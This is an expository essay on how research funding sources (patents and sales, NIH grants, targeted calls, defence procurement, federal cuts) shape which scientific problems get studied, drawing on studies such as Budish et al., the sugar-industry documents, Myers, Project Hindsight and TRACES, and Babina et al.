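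Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life faster trials could have saved. From 1973 to 2003, survival improved for blood cancers whether the prognosis was good or bad, while for other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest. If survival for the other cancers had improved as it did for blood cancers, their average five-year survival rate would have been 13.2 percentage points higher. That is about 1.07 more years of life per patient, or 890,000 years for all U.S. patients diagnosed with those cancers in 2003. If each year of life is valued at $100,000, the loss is $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

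This estimate measures what patients lose because trials are slow. It doesn't measure the harm from commercial incentives, because any funder would get more done with faster trials. The study also can't separate impatience from the effect of patents, so it doesn't rule out the earlier argument that owners care about long-term research because they can sell a company with good prospects.

One remedy is to start the patent term when a drug goes on sale. US law already partly does this by extending some drugs' patents by half a year for each year in trials, up to a maximum of five years. After an 18-year trial, this would raise the remaining patent life from two years to at most seven. A later start would not reduce impatience, though, and patients would pay high prices for longer. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) adds that stronger patents may hold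 back later research, as the patents on engineered mice did. Subsidies for long trials would counter both impatience and short patents, but somebody would have to choose which trials to subsidise.

More surrogate endpoints would help both companies and public funders. The US government paid for the Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Companies could then test heart drugs by measuring blood pressure or cholesterol, and most of the drugs that have helped reduce deaths from heart disease reached the market this way. No single company had much reason to pay for such a study, since its competitors would have benefited too.

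A surrogate endpoint can also mislead. Men with more extensive prostate cancer tend to have more of a protein called PSA in their blood, but PSA doesn't drive the disease, so a drug could lower it without helping anyone live longer. Faster approval based on PSA levels would bring companies more revenue for this misdirected research.

### Patients who can't pay

Better patents and faster trials don't give companies a reason to develop drugs for people who can't pay for them. The size of a market depends on the number of patients and how much each can pay. Suppose a million people with one disease could each pay €1,000 for a cure, while 100 million people with another could each pay €2. The first market would be worth €1 billion and the second only €200 million. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, research on a drug depends on the total income of the people who need it, and if that income is low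 enough, companies do no research at all.

The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) is a nonprofit that develops treatments for infectious diseases that mostly affect poor people in poor countries. It says that drug companies very rarely invest in research on neglected tropical diseases unless a nonprofit partnership brings them in, with support from governments and charities. DNDi depends on such support itself, but the spending figures are consistent with its account. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), based on the annual G-FINDER survey, reports that governments provided 63% of funding for research into neglected diseases in 2023. Total funding was flat and the government share was the lowest on record, but companies and charities together still provided less than two-fifths.

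The research can be valuable even though its commercial market is small. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024), based on the previous year's survey, puts the benefits at more than $100 for every dollar spent. This is an early estimate of the average return, so additional spending could achieve less. Even a tenth of that return would make the work well worth doing, but a company that depended on what these patients can pay would probably still turn it down.

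Partnerships that combine public money with companies' skills have done a good deal to fill the gap. According to Policy Cures Research, the number of products in development for neglected diseases has grown by 55% since 2015, and the share that had reached clinical trials rose from 40% to 56%. Many of these products will fail, so there may still be too few to meet the need. The partnerships are also vulnerable to cuts in public budgets. Ravelo (2025) describes a report that urged governments to keep funding global health research as donors reduced their aid. An October 2025 opinion article in STAT, listed in DNDi's financial report for the year, warned that drug companies' shift away from infectious disease research could be disastrous for the world's poorest people.

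Governments and charities could also create a market by promising in advance to buy a successful product, an approach discussed below. Finkelstein's results give some reason to expect companies to respond. But all six diseases in that study already had a vaccine, and the policies had no visible effect on early research. Developing the first vaccine for a disease requires early research, so a promise to buy might have to be much larger or come with grants for that work.

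### Questions that sellers would rather avoid

Companies also have reason to avoid research that could reduce their sales. Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked for every study of how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research topics, and found 36 (University of Sydney, 2018). Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and showed that companies favour research on things they can sell. Seven used internal documents to show how companies had steered whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, and found that researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could influence the choice of topics.

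The nineteen comparisons don't show that companies set out to hide anything. Budish and colleagues point out that no company would pay for a large trial of whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease, because it couldn't charge people for exercising. The internal documents are better evidence of intent, but they come from industries that were sued or studied by historians, so they may not be typical.

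Food research shows how a gap can arise between what companies fund and the problems that matter most, without anyone falsifying a result. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises another study by Fabbri and colleagues, in which 40% of projects sponsored by food companies dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, while 10% dealt with highly processed food. Drug trials can have a similar gap. The same article cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Doctors learn little from such trials about whether a competitor's drug is better.

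*Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* objects that researchers without company money use the same dubious practices, and that reviewers can detect bias by examining a study's methods. This is a reasonable defence of individual studies, but it doesn't address the studies that were never done. Even if every study of exercise were flawless, nobody would learn anything about processed food from them.

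In 1966 the National Institute of Dental Research, a US government agency, began planning a programme to wipe out tooth decay within a decade. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) traced the sugar industry's response using 319 documents from the papers of a chemist who had advised the industry. The industry's research foundation had acknowledged evidence that sugar damages teeth as early as 1950, but its stated aim was to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". Together with makers of chocolate and sweets, it funded work on an enzyme to break up dental plaque and a vaccine against decay.

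In October 1969 the foundation's successor invited experts to advise on its own research priorities. Eight of the nine members of the NIDR's steering committee took part. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had done research that helped identify table sugar as the worst cause of one kind of decay. The industry group then sent the agency a report on research priorities. Kearns and colleagues compared it line by line with the agency's 1971 call for proposals and found that the agency had copied or closely paraphrased 78% of the report. These passages made up 40% of the agency's description of its priorities.

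The call left out a standard test of how badly different foods damage teeth. Members of the agency's task force had discussed such a test at a workshop in 1970, and nobody had argued against it. Basil Bibby, a member of the steering committee, later recalled that the agency had approved only one or two small grants on the subject, while making hundreds of generous awards for other work. Since the NIDR was the main funder of dental research in the country, no other group could afford to do much.

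Several of the favoured ideas did not work. Mouth rinses with the plaque enzyme worked in animals but failed in people, and the agency ended trials of phosphates in food because the phosphates were ineffective. Fluoride treatments and sealants did better. Tooth decay among children fell by more than 30% during the 1970s, but 64% of children still had some decay in 1980.

It is less certain that the industry changed the agency's mind. In September 1969, before the industry sent its report, the scientific director of the NIDR's in-house research said that eliminating sugar was impractical as a public health measure. He was speaking at an industry symposium, but he may well have believed it anyway. The documents come from one side, and Kearns and colleagues could not interview the people involved. A more recent history, *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness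 and toxicity*, says that the industry essentially ghost-wrote much of the programme's agenda. That is a strong claim, given that 60% of the agenda's lines on research priorities came from elsewhere.

People who worry about such influence usually propose that researchers disclose who paid them. Disclosure helps readers judge existing studies, but it doesn't show which studies nobody did. Public funding could fill those gaps, provided that sellers don't help choose the questions. Taxpayers funded the whole tooth decay programme, and it still neglected the question that most threatened the sugar industry. The National Institutes of Health now has much stricter rules on conflicts of interest, which should make a repeat harder, but such rules can't do much when officials sincerely agree with the industry.

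Competition between sellers can help too, because one company may profit from a fact that another would rather avoid. In 1985, with help from industry, researchers finally agreed on a standard test for foods, but only to support claims that a product was safe for teeth. In 1996 the FDA began to let makers of foods with sugar substitutes say on the label that their products do not promote tooth decay, but it did not require any statement from makers of harmful foods.

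## Do grants lead research to the problems that matter most?

Grant funders don't have to sell anything, so they can consider benefits to people who will never pay for them. The US government paid for the 18-year prostate cancer trial and the Framingham Heart Study. Its grants also helped scientists decipher the human genome and turn AIDS into a survivable illness, as WXXI News notes in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022) compares grants with patents, prizes and procurement contracts, and argues that grants are probably the most effective way to support early-stage research. But funders may still choose less important problems, or fail to persuade scientists to work on the important ones.

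### How a proposal becomes a grant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends more than 80% of its $47.5 billion budget on grants. Under an open invitation, scientists propose whatever they like within the agency's broad aims. In a *targeted call*, NIH sets money aside for a topic it has chosen. Either way, a panel of mostly outside scientists scores each proposal on its merit. An advisory council then weighs merit against other considerations, such as the agency's priorities, and the director of one of NIH's institutes makes the final decision, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains.

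Each review panel covers one scientific field, and proposals compete for the budget of one institute, such as the National Cancer Institute. Reviewers therefore never have to decide whether a dollar would do more good in cancer research or mental health research. Congress largely makes that decision when it divides the budget among the institutes.

Within those limits, applicants to the open competition choose the question, but they have to guess what a panel will like. *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) reports that many scientists think NIH avoids risk, and that some blame its demand for preliminary findings. To produce these findings, applicants may have to do part of the research before anyone funds it, which is easiest if the new project resembles their last one.

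Guessing wrong now has worse consequences. NIH funded 21.3% of applications for research project grants in fiscal year 2023, 18.5% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). At those rates, an applicant with average chances needed fewer than five applications per grant in 2023 and almost eight in 2025. Applications rose by 13% in 2025 while awards fell by 21%, even though NIH spent slightly more.

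Awards fell partly because NIH now pays for more grants in full at the start. An institute with $10 million for new grants can start ten that cost $1 million a year, but only two if it must set aside five years' money for each. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) estimates that the share of new and renewed research project grants paid in full at the start rose from 10% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, then fell to 22% in 2026. The number of new and renewed grants of all types recovered in 2026 to within 2% of its 2024 level. The total number of grants, including those already under way, fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026.

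### What reviewers favour

Fast Grants, a programme that Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu helped run, gave scientists quick money for Covid-19 research. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that in a later survey of recipients, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 64% said the Covid-19 work would not have happened without a Fast Grant. Cowen, Collison and Hsu conclude that the usual system keeps some of the world's best scientists from doing the research they think is best.

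The survey covered 81 people who had all sought and won money outside the usual system. Scientists who were happy with their ordinary grants had less reason to apply. The people who ran the survey were also running an alternative to that system. Even if the 78% figure were accurate for all scientists, it would show that funders have a lot of influence, not that scientists left alone would choose more important problems. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) points out that scientists compete for priority and prestige, so they may not prefer the questions that society would.

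There is better evidence that reviewers dislike very new ideas. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment within a grant competition at a US medical school. They gave each of 142 researchers a random 15 of the 150 proposals to review, all on hormone-related diseases, and hid the names of applicants and reviewers. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower. Because novelty could not be assigned at random, the most novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

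The experiment also showed that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own specialty. The closest reviewers scored proposals about 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones did. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. That helps catch misdirected work. For instance, a specialist in payment faults would be more likely than an outsider to ask whether planted faults resemble natural ones. But the gap also means that a proposal's score depends partly on who reviews it.

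Averaging the scores also hides disagreement among reviewers. If three reviewers score one proposal 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and another 10, 10 and 1, the averages are equal, but the second proposal may have a better chance of being exceptional. In an experiment by Carson and colleagues, biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects that divided reviewers, whereas funding agencies do not. Following the researchers' preferences would change about 10% of funding decisions. The researchers' preference for such projects was weaker when money was tight, so falling success rates probably make panels more cautious.

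### Do the scores predict results?

In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied about 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that grants with better scores tended to have better results. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse than the average funded grant had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*.

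Many of those grants had scores too poor to be funded today. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, therefore reanalyzed the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations among them. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have chosen 58% of those in the top half for citations, compared with 50% in a lottery. The best-scoring 2% did stand out, but scores were a poor guide between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, roughly where the funding cutoff falls.

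The scores still have some value to a funder that makes thousands of awards. In the same data, grants averaged about 10 fewer citations for each percentile their scores were worse, and the median grant received about 128. A ten-percentile difference could therefore matter a lot across a portfolio, even though it is a poor guide to any one grant. Some of the difference in citations comes from the exceptional top 2%, and some may come from older grants, which tended to have worse scores and date from a time when scientists cited fewer papers.

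Funded grants are also an unfair test of reviewers' judgment. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) explain that institutes don't choose at random when they fund proposals with slightly worse scores. Institutes also negotiate with applicants to fix problems that reviewers found, so the review itself may help turn a proposal with a mediocre score into a good project.

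It is hard to say how much research is lost when a panel rejects a good proposal. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants and found that an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication, perhaps because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. Rejection seems to affect particular ideas more than total output, since Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that applicants abandon between a third and half of rejected projects.

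All these studies measure success by publications, citations or patents. Research on a trivial problem could still be well cited, so the studies can't show whether panels find the problems that matter most.

### Which diseases get the money

Comparing research spending on each disease with the harm it causes comes closer to showing whether grants go to the problems that matter most. Coburn notes in *Why researchers change direction* that some diseases receive much more research money than others relative to their global burden. But a mismatch isn't always a mistake. If one disease causes twice as much harm as another, but a dollar of research on it is only a quarter as likely to lead to a treatment, a dollar spent on the less harmful disease does more good on average. National funders also have less reason to consider patients abroad, although governments still provide most of the money for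 neglected diseases.

Scientists respond to need to some extent. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) cites a study by Bhattacharya and Packalen that used the terms in biomedical papers to track what scientists work on. It found that scientists tend to study more common diseases and work in fields where opportunities for discovery are growing.

Politics also affects the choice. When Congress approves NIH's budget, its members regularly ask for research on specific topics. Hegde and Sampat found that NIH often issues targeted calls for research on the diseases members name, and that lobbying by patient groups strongly influences which diseases those are. They also found more lobbying for diseases that cause more harm and offer better scientific opportunities. Lobbyists may therefore direct money fairly well on the whole, while leaving out patients who have nobody to lobby for them.

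NIH staff also dilute these requests. When Congress asked for research on Zika after the outbreak, NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call covering many dangerous microbes. Staff told Myers that they mostly use targeted calls for topics where NIH has no active grants. Thomas Insel, when he was director of the National Institute of Mental Health, described such calls as a way to open up neglected fields and support risky science that might do badly in ordinary review. Targeted calls can therefore correct some of the panels' biases if suitable scientists apply.

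### Paying scientists to change direction

Myers studied how much money it takes to get scientists to apply to targeted calls, using 453 calls from 2006 to 2009. Each call offered about $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

To measure how far scientists would have to move, Myers compared each call with their earlier papers, using the method by which the PubMed database suggests related articles. The similarity between documents *a* and *b* is

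Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*a*) × *w*ⱼ(*b*), where *w*ⱼ(*x*) = λⱼ(*x*) / √*f*ⱼ.

Here *f*ⱼ is how often topic *j* appears in the whole literature, and λⱼ(*x*) reflects how heavily document *x* uses it. Multiplying the two weights puts *f*ⱼ itself in the denominator, so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer than another adds 100 times as much to two documents' similarity. Two papers that both discuss dengue vaccines are probably close, but papers can both mention patients and have little in common.

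This produced about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in roughly one of every 1,800. Myers estimated how much the chance of applying rose with the money on offer and with the similarity between the call's topic and the scientist's own work. The ratio of the two effects gives how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic. A larger sum also attracts more rivals, which discourages scientists from applying. Myers corrected for this by predicting how many rivals each scientist would expect, based on how close other scientists' work was to the call.

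A topic's similarity to scientists' own work affected whether they applied for a grant far more than money did. Being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Persuading a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their own work required about four times as much funding. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year.

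A change of one standard deviation is fairly small. For a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further. Myers also estimates that scientists would need to expect about $4 million before changing their work by 30%, much more than any common NIH grant provides.

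Switching subjects can be expensive, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Scientists who switch also lose the use of specialised knowledge, and many like their current subject. NIH offered little to make up for this. Its targeted grants were only 8–9% larger than open grants in the same research area and year, or 12–22% larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. It isn't surprising that they mostly attracted scientists who were already working on related subjects.

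Targeted grants did at least increase research output. Myers compared proposals of equal quality that had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners of targeted grants published more than losers, and on topics closer to the call. ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* gives the increase in publications as 16–24%, based on a draft. Targeted and open grants had similar effects on the prestige of the journals in which winners published. In the final version, Myers concludes that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than offset the extra cost. However, most of them had changed topic only slightly, so the result may not hold for scientists who would have to change fields.

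### Why a wise funder can still fail to move a field

Suppose a funder correctly identifies a neglected problem and wants 100 established scientists to change their work by 30%. By Myers's estimate, they would have to expect about $400 million in total funding, and a typical grant call offers less than 1% of that. Most of the money wouldn't be wasted, since it would also pay for research, but few funders could afford to redirect many fields this way.

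Scientists who do move to a new topic may not stay there. In Myers's study, the extra publications and the shift towards the new topic both faded after four to five years. When a grant ends, a laboratory still has its old equipment and skills, and the next review panel will want preliminary findings. Myers knows of no grant that pays a laboratory just to change its focus.

These results may still be consistent with the Fast Grants survey, in which most scientists said they would change their research a lot. A project can become much more ambitious while staying close to its old topic, and scientists may count as "a lot" a change that looks small on Myers's scale. Panels could therefore discourage bold projects within a field even though funders struggle to move people between fields.

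A company has an advantage here, because its owner can tell scientists what to work on and hire others if they refuse. A grant funder can get some of the same benefit by training new people who haven't yet specialised. *The NOFO Graveyard* (Ginexi, 2026) describes a funding call that did this. As an NIH programme officer, Elizabeth Ginexi saw that graduate students in the behavioural and social sciences weren't learning to handle large data sets. She spent years persuading 11 NIH institutes to support a training programme, which more than 100 people have completed. NIH also gave major research grants to a record 1,648 early-career scientists in fiscal year 2026, according to NIH (2026).

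NIH is issuing far fewer targeted calls. By Ginexi's count, it published an average of 724 funding announcements a year in 2023 and 2024, but only 120 in 2025. *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (Lorsch, 2026) defends the change on NIH's behalf, arguing that narrow calls can keep scientists from proposing unexpected ideas. Ginexi replies that open grants have always made up most of NIH's funding, and that targeted calls exist for problems scientists aren't already offering to work on. The Human Genome Project, for example, grew out of such calls.

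Myers's 2018 draft found that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits, so NIH may not lose much research output by cutting calls for specific topics. It could still lose research on problems that few scientists would choose for themselves. NIH now lists "Highlighted Topics" that interest it, but funding for each depends on available money, good applications and competing priorities (NIH, *Introducing Highlighted Topics*, 2025). If $2–3 million barely changes what scientists study, a list with no money set aside will probably change it even less.

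Ginexi writes that institute directors and their scientific advisers used to approve targeted calls, but now the NIH director's office, the health department and the White House budget office must also agree. Jennifer Troyer, a former NIH official, told WXXI News that the health department, the budget office or the White House had stopped grants she had already approved. HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026) reports that NIH uses software to search proposals for terms such as "gender" and "vaccination refusal".

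Officials can stop research on a topic more easily than they can start it, because they only have to withdraw the money. NIH ended thousands of grants in 2025, according to Ginexi. Searching grant applications for certain words is less effective, since applicants can often change the wording and keep the project. Ginexi reports that NIH staff already coach applicants on which words to avoid.

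## Which money paid for the ideas behind working technologies?

Another way to compare funders is to start with technologies that work, trace the ideas in them back to their origins, and see who paid. The US Defense Department did this in the 1960s and concluded that nearly all the new ideas in its weapons came from research it had paid for. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which gives grants for basic research, responded with a study that supported the opposite conclusion. Economists have since studied what researchers do when public money suddenly disappears.

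### What the Defense Department found in its weapons

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. By the mid-1960s, some people were suggesting that it could leave much of this work to NASA and the NSF, and that basic research was producing results faster than anyone could use them. The department responded by setting up a study, whose final report is *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

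Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a night-vision scope and a transport aircraft. They compared each system with an older one that did roughly the same job and looked for science or technology that the older one lacked. They asked the designers where each new idea had come from, then asked the person the designers named, and so on until they reached whoever had thought of it. They counted each discovery or invention along the way as a *research event*, meaning a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and documented 710 events in total.

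The department paid directly for 85% of these events, and companies that worked mainly for the military paid for another 9%. Project Hindsight rounds the total to 95%. If every research dollar had been equally likely to help build a weapon, the department's share would have been about 60%, because industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion over the same period.

That comparison is a little unfair, since the $6 billion presumably included the military companies' own spending. If we count only what the department paid for directly, each of its dollars produced about 3.4 times as many events as a dollar from anyone else. That is still a large difference, but the teams looked only at military equipment, and military research is more likely than other research to be used in it.

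Researchers were trying to meet the needs of a specific system in 61% of the events, and of a broad class of weapons in another 27%. About 3% came from work on commercial products. The remaining 9% were scientific research, most of it also aimed at military problems. In a 1967 summary in the journal *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, attributed 0.3% of the events, or about two of the 710, to undirected science.

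### A user with a defined need

Hindsight counts together the money that reached researchers through the department's contracts, grants and laboratory budgets, so these results don't clearly support the case for revenue. The department was a customer that knew what it wanted, but its own laboratories and most university scientists didn't have to sell anything.

The investigators found no sign that the profit motive helped. Companies, military laboratories and universities produced events roughly in proportion to the money they received. The main difference was within universities, where about 75% of the credited events came from special research centres or from programmes with a clear practical mission. The centres, such as MIT's missile guidance laboratory, received less than 25% of the universities' research money. They belonged to nonprofit institutions, but their scientists worked closely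 with the engineers who would use the results.

Researchers usually came up with solutions to problems that users had defined. More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on applications had defined what it needed, but in about 72% of the events, the researchers took the technical initiative. This division of decision rights differs from the one in the theory of early and late research stages, where a company's owner tells scientists which approach to take.

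Military companies funded 9% of the events themselves, and these come closest to research done under revenue pressure. Such companies often did research hoping to win the next contract, and they could recover part of the cost through their existing ones. Hindsight therefore supports working for a user with a defined need, but it provides little evidence about the effect of having to earn a living from sales.

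Even with a defined need, the department sometimes misjudged the state of research. In at least three cases, it began developing a system after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates of the events show that it didn't. For one of these systems, the LANCE missile, about 41% of the events came after development had started. Designers had extrapolated from what they knew, sometimes too optimistically.

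Specialists did not always recognise the best ideas either. The investigators looked more closely at some important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts. The scientists involved had known about each other's work and disagreed sharply about which approach to pursue. The one who turned out to be right had broken away from the group and found new money. Hindsight concludes that every field needs several independent sources of funding. This is an argument for having many funders, whether customers, investors or grantmakers.

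The study also leaves open whether the research solved the most important problems. The investigators counted an idea if a weapon used it, no matter how much good the weapon did. They had hoped to compare the value of the research with its cost but never found a satisfactory way to do it.

### The National Science Foundation's reply

The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in 1966 that the NSF and the White House's Office of Science and Technology had raised concerns about a draft of the findings. The draft described the contribution of recent undirected research as very small. The released version instead emphasised that recent science had contributed most when researchers directed it towards a need.

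The NSF then commissioned a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, followed the history of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation, a technique chemists use to study unstable molecules. About 70% of the events in these histories were *non-mission research*, which scientists had done to understand something, without special regard for its uses.

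Magnetic ferrites are ceramic materials that early computers used for memory. Their history in TRACES begins in 1895 with research on the chemistry of crystals and continues, with gaps of many years, through work on magnetism, ceramics and telecommunications in several countries. Most of the events took place around the 1930s, and the first commercial use came in the early 1950s, after computers had created a demand for such a material. Computer manufacturers did not exist in 1895, so sales to them could not have funded the crystal research.

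| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department, which uses research | NSF, which funds basic research |
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly improved versions of older ones | 5 new civilian innovations |
| How far back | About 20 years, with some exceptions for science | As far as the 1850s |
| Where tracing stopped | After development of the system | At the introduction of the innovation |
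| Main result | 0.3% of events from undirected science | About 70% of events from non-mission research |

### Why the two studies disagree

Critics of Hindsight mostly objected to its short time window. TRACES found that about 70% of non-mission events had happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of events in research aimed at an application. A 20-year window therefore leaves out a larger share of the non-mission events.

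The figures in TRACES give a rough idea of how much a 20-year window matters. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission research, and the window would keep only 21 of those and between 19 and 30 of the other 30. Non-mission research would then make up 41% to 53% of the remaining events. That is well below 70% but far above 0.3%, so the window can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

The choice of cases probably matters more. A new version of a missile shares most of its science with the old version, and Hindsight counted only the differences. If the older system had used a technology in a cruder form, the teams traced it back no further than the development of that system. For instance, five to seven events, including a better way of making steel and a way of welding aluminium, made the new howitzer lighter and gave it about 40% more range than the old one. Nobody would expect undirected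 science to contribute much to improvements like these.

The engineers still depended on older science they had learned from textbooks, such as Newton's laws of motion and Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, but these didn't count as events. Fewer than 16% of the technological events drew on science done after 1935. The rest relied on nineteenth-century theory or trial and error, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation.

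The studies also classified events differently. Each TRACES team decided for itself what counted as non-mission research. The teams could have put some early work on new materials and concepts in that category, while the Hindsight teams might have called the same work technology.

Finally, Hindsight gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a new welding method. Hindsight defends this by pointing out that a guidance computer with transistors would have been useless if its other parts had stayed large and unreliable. That is true, but the parts may not have been equally hard to replace. Engineers who lacked one welding method could probably have found another, but it is much less obvious what they would have used instead of the transistor. The report itself says that people who knew nothing of the quantum theory of solids could hardly have invented the transistor.

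Hindsight's events become rarer towards the early end of its 20-year window, which suggests that no large body of important work came just before it. But the rule about older systems cut many histories short, which would produce much the same pattern, so the decline doesn't settle whether the window left out important work.

Each sponsor got findings that suited it. The Defense Department wanted to know how to run its research efficiently, and it chose to trace the kind of equipment it buys. The NSF needed to justify research without an obvious use, and its staff worked closely with the TRACES team. Neither had to falsify anything, because choosing what to trace and how far back to go was enough to produce very different results.

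Neither study directly compares grants with revenue, either. TRACES classified research by what motivated the scientist, not by who paid, and some of its events took place in company laboratories. Both studies also began with successes, so they can't show how often each kind of funding produces misdirected work, such as undirected projects that led nowhere or military projects that solved problems no weapon had.

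The two results are compatible if undirected science builds up knowledge that people with a practical need use much later. Hindsight has some evidence of this. Basic research aimed at an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some results of undirected research took 20 years or more. A company that needs sales within two or three years could hardly wait for the first kind, let alone the second.

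Support for universities may also have helped by training people. The 23 universities that did most of the Defense Department's academic research awarded 25% of American doctorates but had trained half of the researchers with doctorates who contributed to the events. This is only a correlation, and those universities may also have attracted the best students. Tracing ideas alone would miss any benefit from training.

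Early computing advanced largely by meeting the needs of one public customer. The National Academies explain that the US government was the main force behind computing research in the early Cold War, and that its main motive was defence. The military wanted computers to design weapons and coordinate its forces. Few private buyers would have paid for computers to do either, but the machines turned out to have many other uses.

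### When federal money suddenly shrinks

In 2004 the US government cut what DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, spent on university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One reason it gave was that companies were paying for more university research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to researchers after such cuts. It avoids the main weakness of Hindsight and TRACES because it follows researchers whether or not they produce anything useful.

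The study covers 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. It links records of everyone paid from a research grant, including students and technicians, to tax records, patents and biomedical publications. Each federal funding programme covers a narrow field, such as research on cardiovascular disease. The researchers found 61 programmes whose total funding had been fairly stable for two years, then fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. They compared these with 210 programmes that had never had such a large cut.

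People who had received more than half their money from one of the 61 programmes formed the affected group. There were about 1,300 of them, and about 16,700 in the comparison group. The effect of a cut is the change in the affected group minus the change in the comparison group:

Effect = (affected after − affected before) − (spared after − spared before).

The subtraction removes trends that both groups share. The researchers also compared people within the same university, department and year, and allowed for differences between the projects' lead scientists.

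This works only if the cuts were unrelated to the field's prospects. If Congress had cut programmes because their science was becoming less productive, fewer start-ups would have followed even without the cuts. Babina and colleagues have several reasons to doubt this. Funding usually recovered in less than three years. Interviews and case studies suggested that agencies often cut one programme to spend more on another. And the number of start-ups and patents in the wider industry didn't change after the cuts, though it probably would have fallen if the whole field had been in decline.

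| Outcome | Average in the sample | Change after a cut | Relative change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Federal funding | – | – | −28% |
| Total funding | – | – | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | – | – | +29% |
| Chance of joining a new high-tech firm, per year | 0.23% | −0.18 points | about −80% |
| Chance of a patent, per year | 0.23% | +0.26 points | about +110% |
| Publications per year | 0.30 | −0.05 | −15% |
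| Basic-research publications per year | 0.085 | −0.022 | −26% |

The timing suggests that losing federal money caused these changes. Most grants last three to seven years, so someone with a new grant can keep working through a temporary cut. People whose grants were less than two years old showed little change in patents or start-ups. The effects were concentrated among those with older grants, who were more likely to need new money when it was scarce.

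### How the direction of research changed

After a funding cut, researchers published less basic research, but the number of their papers later cited in patents rose by 29%. They also patented more, and companies became much more likely to own the patents. More than 40% of the company-owned patents belonged to a company that had paid for the research, compared with the 1.6% that Babina and colleagues would expect by chance.

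Contracts help explain this. A federal grant usually leaves the results to the researchers and their university, who can publish them, patent them or start a company. Companies that fund university research typically ask for broad rights to the results. A graduate student whose work belongs to a sponsor can't easily build a business on it.

Babina and colleagues conclude that their results fit best with a shift towards funders who want to own what they pay for. Two simpler explanations fit less well. If people had just become less productive because they had less money, patents should have fallen along with publications. If research had just become more applied, there should have been more high-tech start-ups, but there were fewer. *The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the study that used a somewhat different method, reached a similar conclusion. In that version, a higher share of federal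 money led to fewer but more broadly useful patents and more high-tech start-ups, and made researchers less likely to join an established firm.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the large percentages make it seem. Private money rose from a low base, and its share of a researcher's funding went up by only about three percentage points on average, from an average of 13% across the sample. "Private" funders also include some nonprofits. Such a small shift probably doesn't explain the whole fall in start-ups, although a few researchers may have come to depend heavily on companies without changing the average much.

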